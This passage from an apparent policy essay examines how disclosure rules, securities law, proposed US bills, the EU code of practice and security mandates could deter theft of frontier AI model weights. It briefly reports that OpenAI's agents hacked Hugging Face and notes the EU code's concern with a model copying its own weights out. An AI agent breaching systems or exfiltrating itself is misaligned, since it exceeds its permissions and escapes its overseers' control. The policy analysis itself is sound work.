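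The first report must describe the chain of events, the harm and its victims, what the company is doing about it, and what it recommends the authorities do. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident. A final report is due within 60 days of the resolution and must include a root cause analysis. This is far more than any American state requires.

The code is unclear on whether developers must report a theft that causes no immediate harm. It uses the AI Act's definition of a "serious incident", which requires a consequence such as death, serious damage to property or the disruption of critical infrastructure, so a developer could argue that a silent theft does not qualify. The better reading is that it does, because the code lists exfiltration by name, and that entry would have almost no purpose if a theft also had to cause one of the other listed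 harms. However, the law firm Latham & Watkins, in *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force*, counts the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions that the code leaves unanswered.

The other gap concerns unreleased models. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The code's reporting commitment covers a model's whole life, but a developer might argue that the Act does not apply to a model stolen during training, which could be the developer's most valuable one.

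The breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was a cyberattack, so it fits the five-day category much better than any American one. The Commission could not enforce the code in July 2026 because its powers began in August. It can now fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models.

The code also requires each signatory to set a security goal that covers at least insiders and "non-state external threats", meaning groups roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. Signatories must add any other attackers they expect, which could include states, but the attackers that every signatory must cover are far less capable than the operation of 1,000 specialists and $1 billion that SL5 is meant to withstand. Signatories must publish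 a summary of their framework, with sensitive details removed, where this is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks.

An American developer that discovered a silent theft by a foreign state might therefore have to tell the EU within five days without having to tell California or, unless the federal law on critical infrastructure applied, the US government. Arnold and Llerena note that the AI Act allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with other countries that have signed suitable agreements, so the US government could in principle learn of the theft that way.

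### Bills in Congress

Two federal proposals would close the gap more directly. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, drafted the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) in June, before the Hugging Face breach. The Secretary of Commerce would decide which models and developers pose significant risks to national security or public safety. Those developers would have seven days to report unauthorised access to weights, theft, or an attempted theft that they judged had a credible prospect of success, even if no one was hurt. They would also have to report near misses in which only luck prevented a serious danger, for example if an intruder could have taken the weights but had no interest in them.

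Under the draft, reports would include details that matter in a theft by a state, including any known or suspected attacker, the method of attack, the weakness the attacker exploited and the implications for national security. The Secretary could share reports with the intelligence agencies and would have to inform congressional leaders and the chairs of several committees within 30 days, or within 48 hours if there was an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm.

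Moran's draft would also bar anyone from using a report, or material the developer prepared solely for it, in a civil or criminal case against that developer. Governments could not use the information to regulate the company or take enforcement action against it, although they could use it to respond to a danger or to enforce the reporting duty. The hospital patient's family could still sue, but would have to prove its case from other evidence, such as access logs the developer kept for its own purposes. California's law exempts reports from public records requests but does not stop a court from ordering a developer to hand one over.

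The fine would be up to $2 million, with each day of a continuing violation counted separately. If that applied to silence about a theft, hiding one for a year could bring fines of up to $730 million. This is much more than under the state laws but still well below the $10 billion in the illustration, so the limits on using reports in court would probably do more to encourage honesty than the fine. However, under those limits, an official who learned from a report that a developer's defences were poor could not use the report to penalise the developer for them.

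The other proposal is *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. It reuses the states' list of critical safety incidents but drops the requirement of death or bodily injury for incidents involving model weights or loss of control. Developers would have 72 hours to report any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or any unauthorised modification or exfiltration of them. According to the sponsors' summary, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the reports would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would also write the detailed rules.

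In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, Obernolte's office presents the bill as a single national standard that would prevent a patchwork of state rules on transparency, auditing and reporting. States could no longer set their own rules on these subjects. For theft of weights this would be a clear gain, because the federal definition is broader and reports would go to a government that can act on them.

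Both proposals concern model weights and would not clearly cover some serious intrusions. The hacker who breached OpenAI in 2023 took descriptions of its technology, not a model. The unauthorised users who reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026 could use the model on its servers but did not have the weights. Moran's draft would let the Secretary add other kinds of incident by regulation, which could cover such cases.

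A third bill would give regulators power to restrict or shut down dangerous AI systems. *OpenAI Cyber Incident Fuels Capitol Hill Action*, a notice on Representative Ted Lieu's website that relays a report by POLITICO, describes fines of up to $20 million a day for companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI. Companies would also have to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security and preserve forensic records, including weights and telemetry (automatic records of what a system did), according to *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill*. The bill is mainly about runaway systems, but a duty to preserve records would also be useful after a theft, because it would stop a developer from discarding evidence that investigators and victims need.

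Federal legislation has moved slowly. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* entry listed the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September 2026. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September.

### What investors must learn

American securities law can require a company to disclose a theft of weights that injures nobody, if the theft matters to investors. In July 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, adopted rules on cyber incidents for companies with publicly traded shares. Once such a company decides that an incident is material to investors, it has four business days to publish the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely impact. It must make that decision without unreasonable delay. The SEC's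 definition of an incident includes anything unauthorised on a company's systems that jeopardises the confidentiality of its information, so stealing a copy of the weights clearly qualifies.

The rules also require a company to describe in its annual report how it assesses and manages material cyber risks, how its board oversees them, and which managers are responsible. The company doesn't have to list its controls or state which attackers they would stop.

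A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The theft of a frontier model will often be material, because so much of a developer's value lies in its models. But the test measures only importance to shareholders, not harm to anyone else. If a foreign military copied a model and used it in secret, a developer owned by a very large company could argue that its sales and profits were unaffected. The company would make that judgment itself, without telling anyone.

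Microsoft's experience shows how much discretion companies have over when to disclose a breach. In January 2024 it disclosed that Russian state hackers had read the emails of some of its senior leaders. In the same filing it said that the incident had not materially affected its operations so far, and that it had not yet decided whether the incident was reasonably likely to affect its finances materially. Microsoft chose to publish anyway, but another company with the same facts might have waited.

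Publication also alerts the thief, who may not know that the company has noticed. A confidential report to an authority avoids this problem. The SEC's rules let a company delay public disclosure if the US attorney general finds that it would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The first delay lasts up to 30 days and can be extended.

The future of the four-day rule is uncertain. In May 2025 five banking associations asked the SEC to repeal it, arguing among other things that early disclosure interferes with investigations and that criminals have used the rule to pressure their victims. In November 2025 the SEC also dropped its case against SolarWinds, the software company that Russian intelligence had hacked. The SEC had accused the company and its security chief of misleading investors about the quality of its security, but a judge had dismissed most of the claims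 in 2024.

Securities rules apply to only some frontier developers. Google, Microsoft and Meta are publicly traded or have a publicly traded parent, while OpenAI was privately owned when the hacker got into its messaging system. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. The four-day rule applies to a company once its registration takes effect, not merely because it has filed.

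A company that sells shares must also describe the main risks of the investment in its prospectus. Technology companies routinely warn that hackers may steal their intellectual property and that their insurance may not cover the loss. Nearly every company gives such warnings, so investors can learn little from them about how well a particular company is protected.

In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders proceed with a claim that Google's parent, Alphabet, had misled them by leaving its general warnings about security unchanged after it discovered a flaw that had exposed users' data. By the same reasoning, a developer that knew of a material theft would risk a similar claim if it told investors only that someone might steal its weights.

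## Does compulsory disclosure improve security?

A developer that has to publish its security practices or report its breaches can still keep weak defences. Disclosure improves security only if somebody reacts to the information or the developer expects them to.

Customers could respond to a disclosure by moving to a better protected rival, and investors by selling their shares. Employees could press managers to fix a weakness, or leave. Legislators could step in, as members of Congress tried to do after OpenAI revealed in July 2026 that its agents had hacked Hugging Face. Disclosure can also help without embarrassing anyone, because victims can use a breach report as evidence in a lawsuit and other developers can learn from it which intruder to look for. Over time, insurers and the writers of security standards can see from such reports which defences fail.

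Since 2003, California has required companies to tell people when an intruder has obtained their personal information, and by 2018 every other American state had a similar law. Because the states acted in different years, researchers can compare those that had just passed a law with those that had not yet done so.

### Did notification laws reduce identity theft?

Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, estimated the effect of these laws using victims' complaints to the Federal Trade Commission between 2002 and 2009. After controlling for lasting differences between states, national trends, unemployment, income and other kinds of fraud, they found that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by an average of 6.1%.

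An earlier draft by Romanosky and colleagues, which estimated that disclosure laws reduced identity theft by 5.7%, suggests that the benefit did not last. Identity theft was about 3% lower a year after a law took effect, but from eighteen months onwards the estimated effect was smaller and could have been due to chance. Stricter laws worked no better than weaker ones.

The laws could have worked by prompting people to protect themselves, for instance by freezing their credit records, or companies to spend more on security. The study could not separate the two. A brief effect fits the first explanation better, since people may act on the first letter and ignore later ones, whereas improvements in company security should last.

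Breach counts are hard to interpret because disclosure laws make companies report breaches that they would once have hidden. *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* (Vaaler and Greenwood, 2023) found no significant change in the number or size of breaches between 2005 and 2019, even where the law let residents sue. The total could have stayed the same if companies prevented some breaches and disclosed others. The paper's identity theft result is less affected by this problem because it relies on victims' complaints. It shows a fall up to 2010 but no significant change over the whole period.

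Other researchers have used the same staggered dates and found that breaches did fall, and that companies covered by the laws were more likely to appoint executives with IT expertise. The effect on breaches is therefore still disputed.

### What companies changed

*Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms’ Investment* (Murciano-Goroff, 2019) measures how quickly 213,810 companies updated their web server software, instead of counting breaches. Many of these updates fix known security flaws. Web servers usually send their software version to each visitor's computer, and the paper uses copies of these messages saved by the Internet Archive, a non-profit library of old web pages.

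California's law led companies based there to run software that was 1.8% to 2.8% newer than it would otherwise have been. In one comparison the gain was about ten days. Companies with the most popular websites gained about a month. Companies with older software were more likely to suffer a breach, so this was an improvement. But updating a web server is far cheaper than the isolated storage that RAND recommends for weights at SL4.

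Murciano-Goroff also describes research by Miller and Tucker, who found that companies encrypted more of their data in states where the law excused them from reporting the loss of encrypted data. Companies seem to respond more to a specific reward than to a general threat of embarrassment. The Atlantic Council's *Who’s afraid of the SEC* interprets the research on disclosure more optimistically, as evidence that disclosure can encourage companies to invest in security and reduce future risk. The web server results support that interpretation, though they suggest the extra investment is modest.

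### Do customers and investors punish a breach?

In September 2014 the American home improvement chain Home Depot apparently learned from a journalist that hackers had been stealing its customers' card details for months. They had got in with a supplier's login and taken 56 million card numbers. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024) uses debit card purchases at 302 stores over 20 weeks to look for a fall in sales. At 188 of the stores, angry customers could easily switch to a rival chain, Lowe's, which had a branch within three miles. The other 114 had no Lowe's that close. After the news, sales moved in much the same way at both groups of stores.

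Hydari and colleagues conclude that the fear of losing customers, which is supposed to make notification laws work, may be largely unfounded, but their figures are less decisive. The margin of error on sales is wide enough to include a fall of roughly 15%. The estimate for store visits is more precise and makes a fall of more than about 5% unlikely. The study also covers only one retailer, and many of its customers could rely on their banks to replace a stolen card.

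Share prices give a broader picture. Researchers estimate how a company's shares would have moved with the market, and treat any difference around the date of the news as investors' reaction. Campbell and others found in 2003 that losses were clear only when intruders had reached confidential data. *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, by Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues, found an average fall of about 0.9% for incidents from 2012 to 2022. The fall was not statistically significant after allowing for the way similar companies' shares move together and for the extra volatility that an incident causes. Data breaches caused larger losses than other incidents, averaging 1.3%, or $1.9 billion, and the average loss in the health sector was 5.2%.

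For a developer worth $500 billion, a 1.3% fall in the share price would be a loss of $6.5 billion. The $2 billion security programme in the earlier illustration cuts the risk of theft by 15 percentage points, so if investors learned of every theft, it would save shareholders just under $1 billion on average. They would still not want to pay for it, because it costs more than it saves them. The $6.5 billion also cannot simply be added to the $5 billion loss that the illustration already assumes for the developer, because a fall in the share price is largely investors' estimate of that loss.

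### Two years of the SEC's rule

Investors seem to care much more about the incident reports that the SEC's 2023 rule requires than about the annual descriptions of cyber risk management. *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosures and Capital Markets* (2026), a doctoral thesis at the University of Washington, found that companies now disclose breaches far sooner after discovery. The first reports are shorter and less specific than before, but companies are more likely to follow them with updates. Share prices reacted more strongly to these filings than to breach disclosures made elsewhere, even after accounting for the incident's severity.

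Compulsory reports of cybersecurity incidents are rare. Debevoise's *Key Takeaways from a Year of Cybersecurity Incident Reporting on Form 8-K* (2025) counted 26 companies that had used the form's compulsory section in just over a year. Many early reports said the incident had no material impact, so the companies may not have needed to file them there. The SEC clarified in May 2024 that the section was only for material incidents. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025) found that 26 of the 41 companies that had reported incidents since April 2024 used a voluntary section instead. Some companies evidently tell investors more than the rule requires, perhaps because their lawyers are cautious.

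Haapamäki and Sihvonen, in *Mandatory cybersecurity disclosure*, studied the annual descriptions that 3,440 companies filed in 2024. The median company wrote 29 new sentences about cybersecurity and kept almost everything it already said about cyber risk elsewhere in its report. Among 1,204 companies whose reports did not coincide with earnings news, they found no effect on share prices or trading volumes from longer, more specific or less padded descriptions. Financial analysts did not discuss cybersecurity noticeably more in calls with American companies than with foreign ones that the rule did not cover.

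Investors may have ignored the descriptions because they contained little, or because any serious news had already come out in an incident report. Experts interviewed for the study thought the rule's main benefit was inside companies, according to the University of Vaasa's *Companies disclose more on cybersecurity*. Staff had to write down who was responsible for what, and senior managers paid more attention. These changes could well improve security, but the study did not measure whether the companies became harder to hack.

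### From personal data to model weights

A company that loses personal data knows whose data it was and can warn them. Those people can then cancel a card or freeze their credit, and such precautions may account for much of the fall in identity theft that Romanosky and colleagues found. When a model is stolen, the developer doesn't know who will be harmed. Nobody could have warned the hospital patient in the earlier example, because nobody knew which hospital the hackers would choose.

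A warning that a model has been stolen could still help other developers, and it could help the government prepare for an adversary that has the model. These few recipients have skilled security staff, so a warning may do more good than a data-breach letter to a consumer. But they would need to know how the thief got in, which a developer would not want to publish.

Customers will probably put even less pressure on a developer whose weights are stolen than shoppers put on Home Depot after its breach, because they lose less from the theft. Some businesses might worry that an intruder who reached the weights could also reach their data. The main exception is a government that buys AI for its armed forces, because it has its own reason to keep the model from a rival.

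Investors' reaction to a theft of model weights is harder to predict. After a breach of personal data, a company pays for notification letters, call centres, credit monitoring and lawsuits, but a theft of weights brings few of these costs until somebody proves harm. Shareholders would still be alarmed if a competitor had the model, though less so if an intelligence service kept it to itself.

Insurers and standard-setters would also learn more slowly. Research on notification laws draws on thousands of breaches, but a handful of frontier developers might report one theft in several years, so each report would have to be detailed enough to be useful by itself.

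### Does publishing security practices help attackers?

Business groups objected to the SEC's rule, arguing that detailed descriptions would show hackers how a company defends itself. There is some evidence that visible security can attract skilled intruders. Hydari and colleagues cite research by Li and others, who found that spending on security reduced breaches at less digitalised organisations but increased them at highly digitalised ones. They attribute the increase to sophisticated hackers, who treat the spending as a hint about which targets are worth attacking. Another possible explanation is that organisations that spend more notice more of their breaches.

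A foreign intelligence service can tell that a frontier developer is a valuable target without seeing its security budget. A developer can redact its unfinished defences, as the state laws allow, and still publish which attackers it expects to stop, how often outsiders test its defences, and whether those outsiders agree with its assessment. A capable state would not be surprised if a developer admitted to being at SL3, since outside experts already say so publicly.

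Publishing comparisons between developers is riskier. If several companies have models of similar quality, a ranking of their security would show spies which one is easiest to steal from. Officials could see the ranking first and give the weakest company a few months to improve before publication. This would protect the company only if it could fix its weaknesses in that time, which is unrealistic for the facilities and hardware that SL5 requires.

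### Can companies comply without informing anyone?

Compulsory disclosures can reveal little about a company's security. Haapamäki and Sihvonen found that, under the SEC's rule, companies with a history of cyberattacks or known weaknesses in their computer controls did not write longer or more specific descriptions than others. Companies tended to describe themselves much as their peers did, and those facing a higher risk of lawsuits gave less detail. Few companies volunteer information about their security spending. *Disclosure of Cybersecurity Investments and the Cost of Capital* suggests that they may think it safer to say nothing when they see no evidence that disclosure benefits them.

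Disclosure rules should require facts that readers can compare. Romanosky and colleagues cite research finding that publishing restaurants' hygiene ratings led to better inspection results and fewer food-borne illnesses. They also describe an American programme that makes factories report how much of each toxic substance they release. The companies whose shares fell most after the figures came out later cut their emissions the most.

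A developer could likewise report how many people are able to copy its weights, how many problems found in its last penetration test remain unfixed, and what security level an outside assessor gave it. These figures would be much harder to make vague than a description of its "risk management process". But diners avoid a dirty restaurant because they might fall ill, and most of a developer's customers have no such reason to care about its security rating. Legislators and government procurement officials are the most likely to act on it.

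### Does a duty to report reward finding less?

Companies have to report only the incidents they discover, so compulsory disclosure gives them another reason, besides liability, not to look. They may also lie about when they discovered an incident. *Timely Cybersecurity Disclosure and Information Manipulation* (Lin and She, 2025) examined 250 material incidents that companies disclosed between 2010 and 2021. In 24% of cases, company insiders sold unusually large amounts of shares in the ten days before their company's stated discovery date. These sales spared the insiders an average loss of 4.8% over the following 180 days.

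The evidence is indirect, because an executive could have sold shares on a suspicion that the company had not yet confirmed. Still, the pattern was stronger for severe incidents and for companies that faced a reporting deadline, as one would expect if companies were trying to gain time. It was weaker at companies with strong internal controls or a high risk of lawsuits. The threat of a lawsuit therefore seems to make companies more honest about their breaches, although vaguer about their defences.

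Legislators can weaken developers' incentive to avoid discovering thefts. They can count the reporting deadline from when a developer has good reason to suspect a theft, as New York and Illinois do, and protect the contents of reports from use in court, as Representative Moran's draft would. They can also require developers to keep detailed records of access to the weights, so that investigators can later establish what the company should have noticed.

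Compulsory disclosure works best when a company fears that somebody else will find the theft first. Home Depot could not have hidden its breach for long, because criminals have to sell or use stolen card numbers, and banks and journalists notice. An AI developer that does not look for thefts by states can be fairly confident that no one else will reveal them.

### Confidential reports to security agencies

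A developer could send its detailed reports to a security agency instead of publishing them. This would avoid alerting the thief, allow more detail, and spare an honest developer some embarrassment. The agency could also compare a strange login at one developer with what it knows about foreign hacking groups and warn other developers. It might even tell a developer about a theft that the company had missed, as the State Department did when it alerted Microsoft to the 2023 intrusion into its email service.

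There is little evidence on how well reporting to authorities works. EU rules emphasize reports to authorities and internal documentation more than American rules do, but the University of Vaasa article does not compare the results. Some American notification laws require a report to a regulator as well as to consumers, and Public Citizen's *Study examines whether data breach notification laws work* notes that scholars have generally ignored such differences. Even clear evidence would be of limited use for frontier AI, because a state attorney general who receives a notice about stolen customer records does not investigate espionage.

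Secrecy also has drawbacks, because only the agency could put pressure on developers. It might fail to act on a report to protect its sources, or because publicity would embarrass the government. Like the mutual insurer described earlier, it would also become a target for foreign intelligence services. In January 2024 hackers broke into a US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency system that held chemical plants' security plans, although the agency found no evidence that they had copied anything.

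A law could keep some of the public pressure by requiring a confidential report at once and a public summary after the developer has closed the security gap. The summary would have to name the company, because the anonymised yearly summaries that California, New York and Illinois plan will put little pressure on any particular developer.

### Disclosure when nobody notices the theft

If a foreign intelligence service copies a model and the developer does not detect it, the developer can truthfully report that it knows of no theft. A developer that has had no theft can report the same thing, so nobody can tell the two apart from their incident reports, whether those reports are public or confidential.

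Disclosure of security practices can reveal a missing safeguard even when no theft has happened or been noticed. Murciano-Goroff could compare how well more than 200,000 companies maintained their servers without knowing which ones hackers had entered. An annual report could similarly reveal that a developer has not limited how fast data can leave its storage, while there is still time to fix it.

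Disclosure could also reveal how likely a developer is to notice a theft. Outside testers could try to copy a decoy file from the systems that hold the weights, and the developer could report how often its monitoring caught them. The careless developer in the illustration faces a 20% risk of theft. If it reports no thefts and its monitoring catches nine in ten, the chance that one occurred anyway is about 2%. If its monitoring catches only one in ten, the chance is still about 18%, so the report barely changes the estimate. The monitoring would catch a state less often than it caught the testers, because the testers would have less time and skill.

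Readers would need to trust these figures. Anyone can check the software version on a public web server, but only people with access to a developer's systems can check its storage and monitoring. The state laws' penalties for false statements therefore deter a developer only if someone, such as the auditors that Illinois will require from 2028, can find out that a statement was false.

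## How do the three routes compare with security rules, and can they be combined?

Suppose a foreign intelligence service gets into a developer's network through a supplier and copies the weights of its most capable model. The developer had decided against the $2 billion security programme in the earlier illustration. What happens next depends on what people find out. Nobody might ever notice the theft. The developer might discover it a month later, with no known harm. Or hackers might use the model against American hospitals two years later, patients might die, and investigators might trace the attack to the stolen copy.

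### One theft, three endings

If nobody notices the theft, nobody sues, and the developer makes no insurance claim and has nothing to report. Liability, insurance and incident reporting could then only have helped beforehand, by making the developer afraid of a theft that would come to light. A duty to publish security practices applies whether or not a theft is discovered, but the developer may redact the weakness that the spies used. A mandate helps most in this case, because inspectors can find a missing safeguard and order the developer to install it whether or not anyone has stolen anything.

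If the developer finds the theft but sees no harm, nobody has an injury to sue over. An insurer may pay for investigators and lawyers, unless the policy excludes all state-backed operations. A developer that has signed the EU's code should report the theft within five days, but the American state laws require no report until someone is hurt. Under the strictest regime that Mitch and colleagues sketch, the developer would have 72 hours to tell a federal regulator, which could then inspect its systems and set deadlines for repairs.

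If investigators trace the hospital attack to the model, liability works much better than usual, because victims can rarely prove that link themselves. The families would still have to show that the developer was careless and that its carelessness let the thieves in. A security mandate would not compensate them, but if the developer had broken its rules, that would be strong evidence of carelessness.

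| Route | Before any theft | Nobody notices | Found, no visible harm | Attack traced to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | Developer buys the cheaper defences | No effect | Probably no claim, and a reason to stay quiet | Developer pays for proven injuries, as far as it can |
| Insurance | Developer meets the insurer's conditions, if it buys cover | No effect | May pay for investigators and lawyers | Pays what the developer owes, up to a limit, unless an exclusion applies |
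| Disclosure | Developer publishes its practices, with redactions | Nothing to report | Report to the EU, and to investors if the theft is material | Report to American states as well |
| Mandate | Developer meets a standard and admits inspectors | Inspectors can still penalise missing defences | Report, repairs, and a penalty if it broke the rules | The same, and victims can cite the broken rule |
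| Who bears the cost | Developer pays for defences, taxpayers for any inspectors | Victims bear all the harm | Developer, and perhaps its insurer | Developer and insurer, then victims and taxpayers |

The developer pays for harm to outsiders only if a theft leads to a traced attack, so the effect of liability depends on how likely that is. In the illustration, the developer buys the programme only if at least one theft in twelve ends in payment, or one in six if it can pay at most $50 billion.

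### What a security mandate could look like

Mitch and colleagues developed their options from case studies of American security rules and 17 interviews with people in government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. Besides the federal law described at the start, they sketch two schemes that developers could choose to join. In one, a developer would need a security authorisation before federal agencies could use its models. In the other, an industry consortium would write a standard, send in outside auditors and publish the names of the companies that passed. Their fourth option is voluntary cooperation with the government, without a binding standard.

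| Approach | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal law | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

These ratings are judgments. Mitch and colleagues found too little public data on the regulated companies' security to say which kind of regime works best, and they spoke to relatively few current employees of AI companies. They still argue persuasively that if developers can leave a scheme, its standard can't be much stricter than they will accept.

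The federal law would divide developers into tiers by the computing power used in training. Those in the top tier, above 10^26 operations, would have to show that they could keep capable states from accessing, copying or tampering with their weights. They could choose their own methods, but officials would have to approve their plans. The performance standards would aim for roughly SL3 to SL4, so even compliance with this law would not guarantee protection against a state's top-priority operation. Mitch and colleagues suggest the equivalent of SL5 only in the federal authorisation scheme, for models that handle secret and top secret data. A developer could avoid that requirement by turning down classified work.

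The proposed fines may also be too low on their own. For the worst violations, Mitch and colleagues suggest at least $10 million, plus a daily penalty of perhaps $5 million until the developer fixes the problem. The developer in the illustration saves $1.25 billion by refusing the programme, after allowing for its own expected losses from theft. The fine would take about eight months to reach that sum, and Mitch and colleagues would cap total fines at a share of yearly revenue, such as 2%. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, a 2% cap is $1 billion, so paying the maximum fine would be cheaper than complying.

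The regulator's power to suspend operations would matter much more. Stopping that company from offering its models would cost it about $137 million in sales a day, and a ten-day suspension would cost it more than it had saved. Unlike damages in court, this threat works even if nobody ever discovers a theft. But a regulator might hesitate to suspend a company whose models hospitals, banks and the armed forces rely on. Mitch and colleagues found that regulators in other industries use their penalties sparingly and usually give companies time to correct a problem.

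### What other industries' rules got wrong

Security rules go out of date. An independent review that Mitch and colleagues cite found that the Department of Homeland Security had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for high-risk chemical plants in more than a decade, and that some plants no longer considered it relevant. The programme's legal authority expired in 2023, so the government can't enforce the rules. A threshold of 10^26 training operations could go out of date even faster, because better training methods let developers build a more capable model with the same computing power.

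Regulators also lack detailed standards for some of the security measures they might require. Mitch and colleagues compared 126 of RAND's measures for SL2 to SL4 with five existing sets of security guidance and found no detailed standard for several important measures, including drills in which a team tries to steal the model weights. The National Institute of Standards and Technology could write the missing standards, but it works by consensus, and developers might have changed their systems by the time it finished.

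Companies can also follow rules without becoming secure. A security expert told Mitch and colleagues that detailed requirements can become a box-ticking exercise, in which a company assumes it is safe once it has completed the listed steps. The risk is greater when the attacker is an intelligence service, which can look for whatever the list leaves out. Rules that set a goal, such as keeping states away from the weights, partly avoid this problem. But then an official has to judge whether a plan would achieve the goal, which takes skills that few regulators have.

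Regulators need enough staff too. HIPAA, the American health privacy law, covers more than a million organisations, but the office that enforces it lost 30% of its investigators between 2010 and 2023 and at one point had only 60. Frontier AI would be easier to oversee because there are few leading developers. The proposed federal law would reduce this advantage by also requiring developers of much smaller models to register.

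The most serious objection is that strict security slows research and helps foreign rivals, who may face no such rules. A rule that binds every American developer removes the fear of falling behind American competitors, but not Chinese ones. However, theft also helps foreign rivals. Suppose American developers are six months ahead and a theft would wipe out that lead. A programme that cuts the risk of theft by 15 percentage points then saves 0.9 months of the lead on average. If the programme delayed research by more than that, it would reduce the expected lead, although it might still be worthwhile because of the harm a thief could do.

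The calculation favours measures that protect model weights without slowing everyone who works on them. Limiting how fast data can leave a server probably delays researchers less than moving their work to isolated facilities, but nobody has published measurements of either delay.

### Europe's flexible version

The EU's code of practice is the closest thing to a security mandate now in force for frontier developers. Kodama and Chen explain that each signatory must put adequate defences in place as well as set the security goal described earlier. The goal must reflect the current and expected capabilities of the developer's models, so it should rise as they become more capable. It covers threats from insiders, including a model that tries to copy its own weights out of the company. The defences may become stricter as a model moves through development.

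This design avoids some of the problems with detailed rulebooks, because the developer can change its methods without new legislation. It also lets the developer make the most important decision, because a signatory has to plan for attacks by states only if it expects them. Any leading developer would find it hard to say that it doesn't expect them, and the European Commission could challenge a goal that left states out. But a company can leave the code and show by other means that it complies with the AI Act.

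### Who should pay for defence against states?

Developers sometimes argue that stopping foreign spies is the government's job. American nuclear law accepted a similar argument in 1967, when Paul Siegel of Miami objected to plans for two reactors about 25 miles south of the city because Cuba might bomb them. The federal agency that licensed reactors refused to consider the danger and put its policy into a rule, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* (1967). Under the rule, a company applying to build a reactor need not include measures specifically to protect it against attack or sabotage by an enemy of the United States, "whether a foreign government or other person".

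In *Siegel v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1968), the D.C. Circuit held that the agency had the power to adopt a policy of not requiring companies to design reactors to withstand enemy attack. The agency had argued that no private company could design a reactor to withstand every modern weapon, that defence was the armed forces' responsibility, and that the whole nation shared the risk of attack. The court said the agency had decided that requiring such protection would "stifle utterly" the peaceful use of atomic energy.

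The precedent is weaker for stolen weights than it looks, because the judges also said that Congress did expect private companies to keep nuclear materials "secure against loss or diversion". Copying a model is much more like stealing those materials than like bombing a reactor. The regulator has separate requirements against theft for plants that process material suitable for weapons.

Since then the regulator has moved away from asking who the attacker is. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Design Basis Threat* (2007) describes the attacks that operators must be ready to defeat, whoever sponsors them. These include several armed groups attacking together, help from insiders, truck and boat bombs, and cyberattacks. Operators only have to defeat attacks that a private security force can reasonably be expected to handle. They don't have to defend against a hijacked airliner, because shooting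 down aircraft takes military weapons, but they must still prepare to limit the damage.

This test suits AI better than asking whether the attacker is an enemy state, since nobody may ever learn who copied a model. A company can isolate its storage, restrict access and monitor how its staff use the weights, so it would have to do those things even if the likely thief is a foreign government. It couldn't be expected to defeat 1,000 specialists with a $1 billion budget by itself. Developers would have a weaker excuse than nuclear operators in one respect, because the law forbids private guards to own anti-aircraft missiles but doesn't stop a developer from building more secure data centres. However, developers don't have access to secret intelligence or a state's powers to investigate people.

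The nuclear regulator can also keep its rules current without helping attackers. It describes the threat in general terms in a published rule and gives operators details, such as the weapons to expect, in confidential documents. It reviews the threat with intelligence and law enforcement agencies and can revise those documents without rewriting the rule. An AI regulator could do the same if developers had staff with the security clearances to read the confidential documents.

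Some people would have taxpayers bear more of the cost, since much of the benefit of keeping a model from a rival state goes to the public. In the illustration, a subsidy of a little over $1.25 billion would persuade the developer to buy the programme, which prevents $15 billion of expected harm to outsiders. The subsidy would work even if nobody noticed a theft. But taxpayers would be paying a company to guard something dangerous that it chose to build and profits from, and every developer would have a reason to say it needed the money. I think developers should pay for the protection a private company can provide, and the government should supply the capabilities only a state has.

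#### Intelligence, testing and vetting

Mitch and colleagues list several kinds of government help that cost developers little. Agencies could tell developers which foreign services are trying to steal models and how. One industry expert they interviewed said officials share too many technical details that companies can find themselves, and too little information that would help executives decide how much to spend. Agencies could give security clearances to more of the developers' staff, or write short declassified summaries. They could also choose one office to deal with developers, who now face a confusing number of contacts.

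Government testers could imitate a state attacker more closely than private testers can. A Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency team spent eight months testing one federal agency's defences, whereas private tests seem to last two or three months on average. Some government teams also use classified reports on foreign hackers' methods. Nuclear plants already face similar tests. After 2001, Congress required the nuclear regulator to run mock attacks on them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities*.

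The government could also help to vet developers' employees, as it does for some transport workers. This would address insider threats, which server upgrades cannot eliminate, but it would be intrusive and might exclude talented foreign researchers on weak evidence.

If this help is voluntary, a developer can ignore it. Accepting it can also be legally risky, because a warning from an intelligence agency is evidence that the developer knew about the danger, so a developer that expects to be sued might prefer a vague briefing. A rule could avoid this by making the warnings and tests compulsory for every leading developer.

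### Who checks the developer?

Liability, insurance, disclosure and security rules all need someone outside the company to find out how good its security is. Insurers can't price a risk they don't understand, readers can't rely on a published framework that nobody has checked, and a regulator can't enforce a rule if it takes the company's word on compliance.

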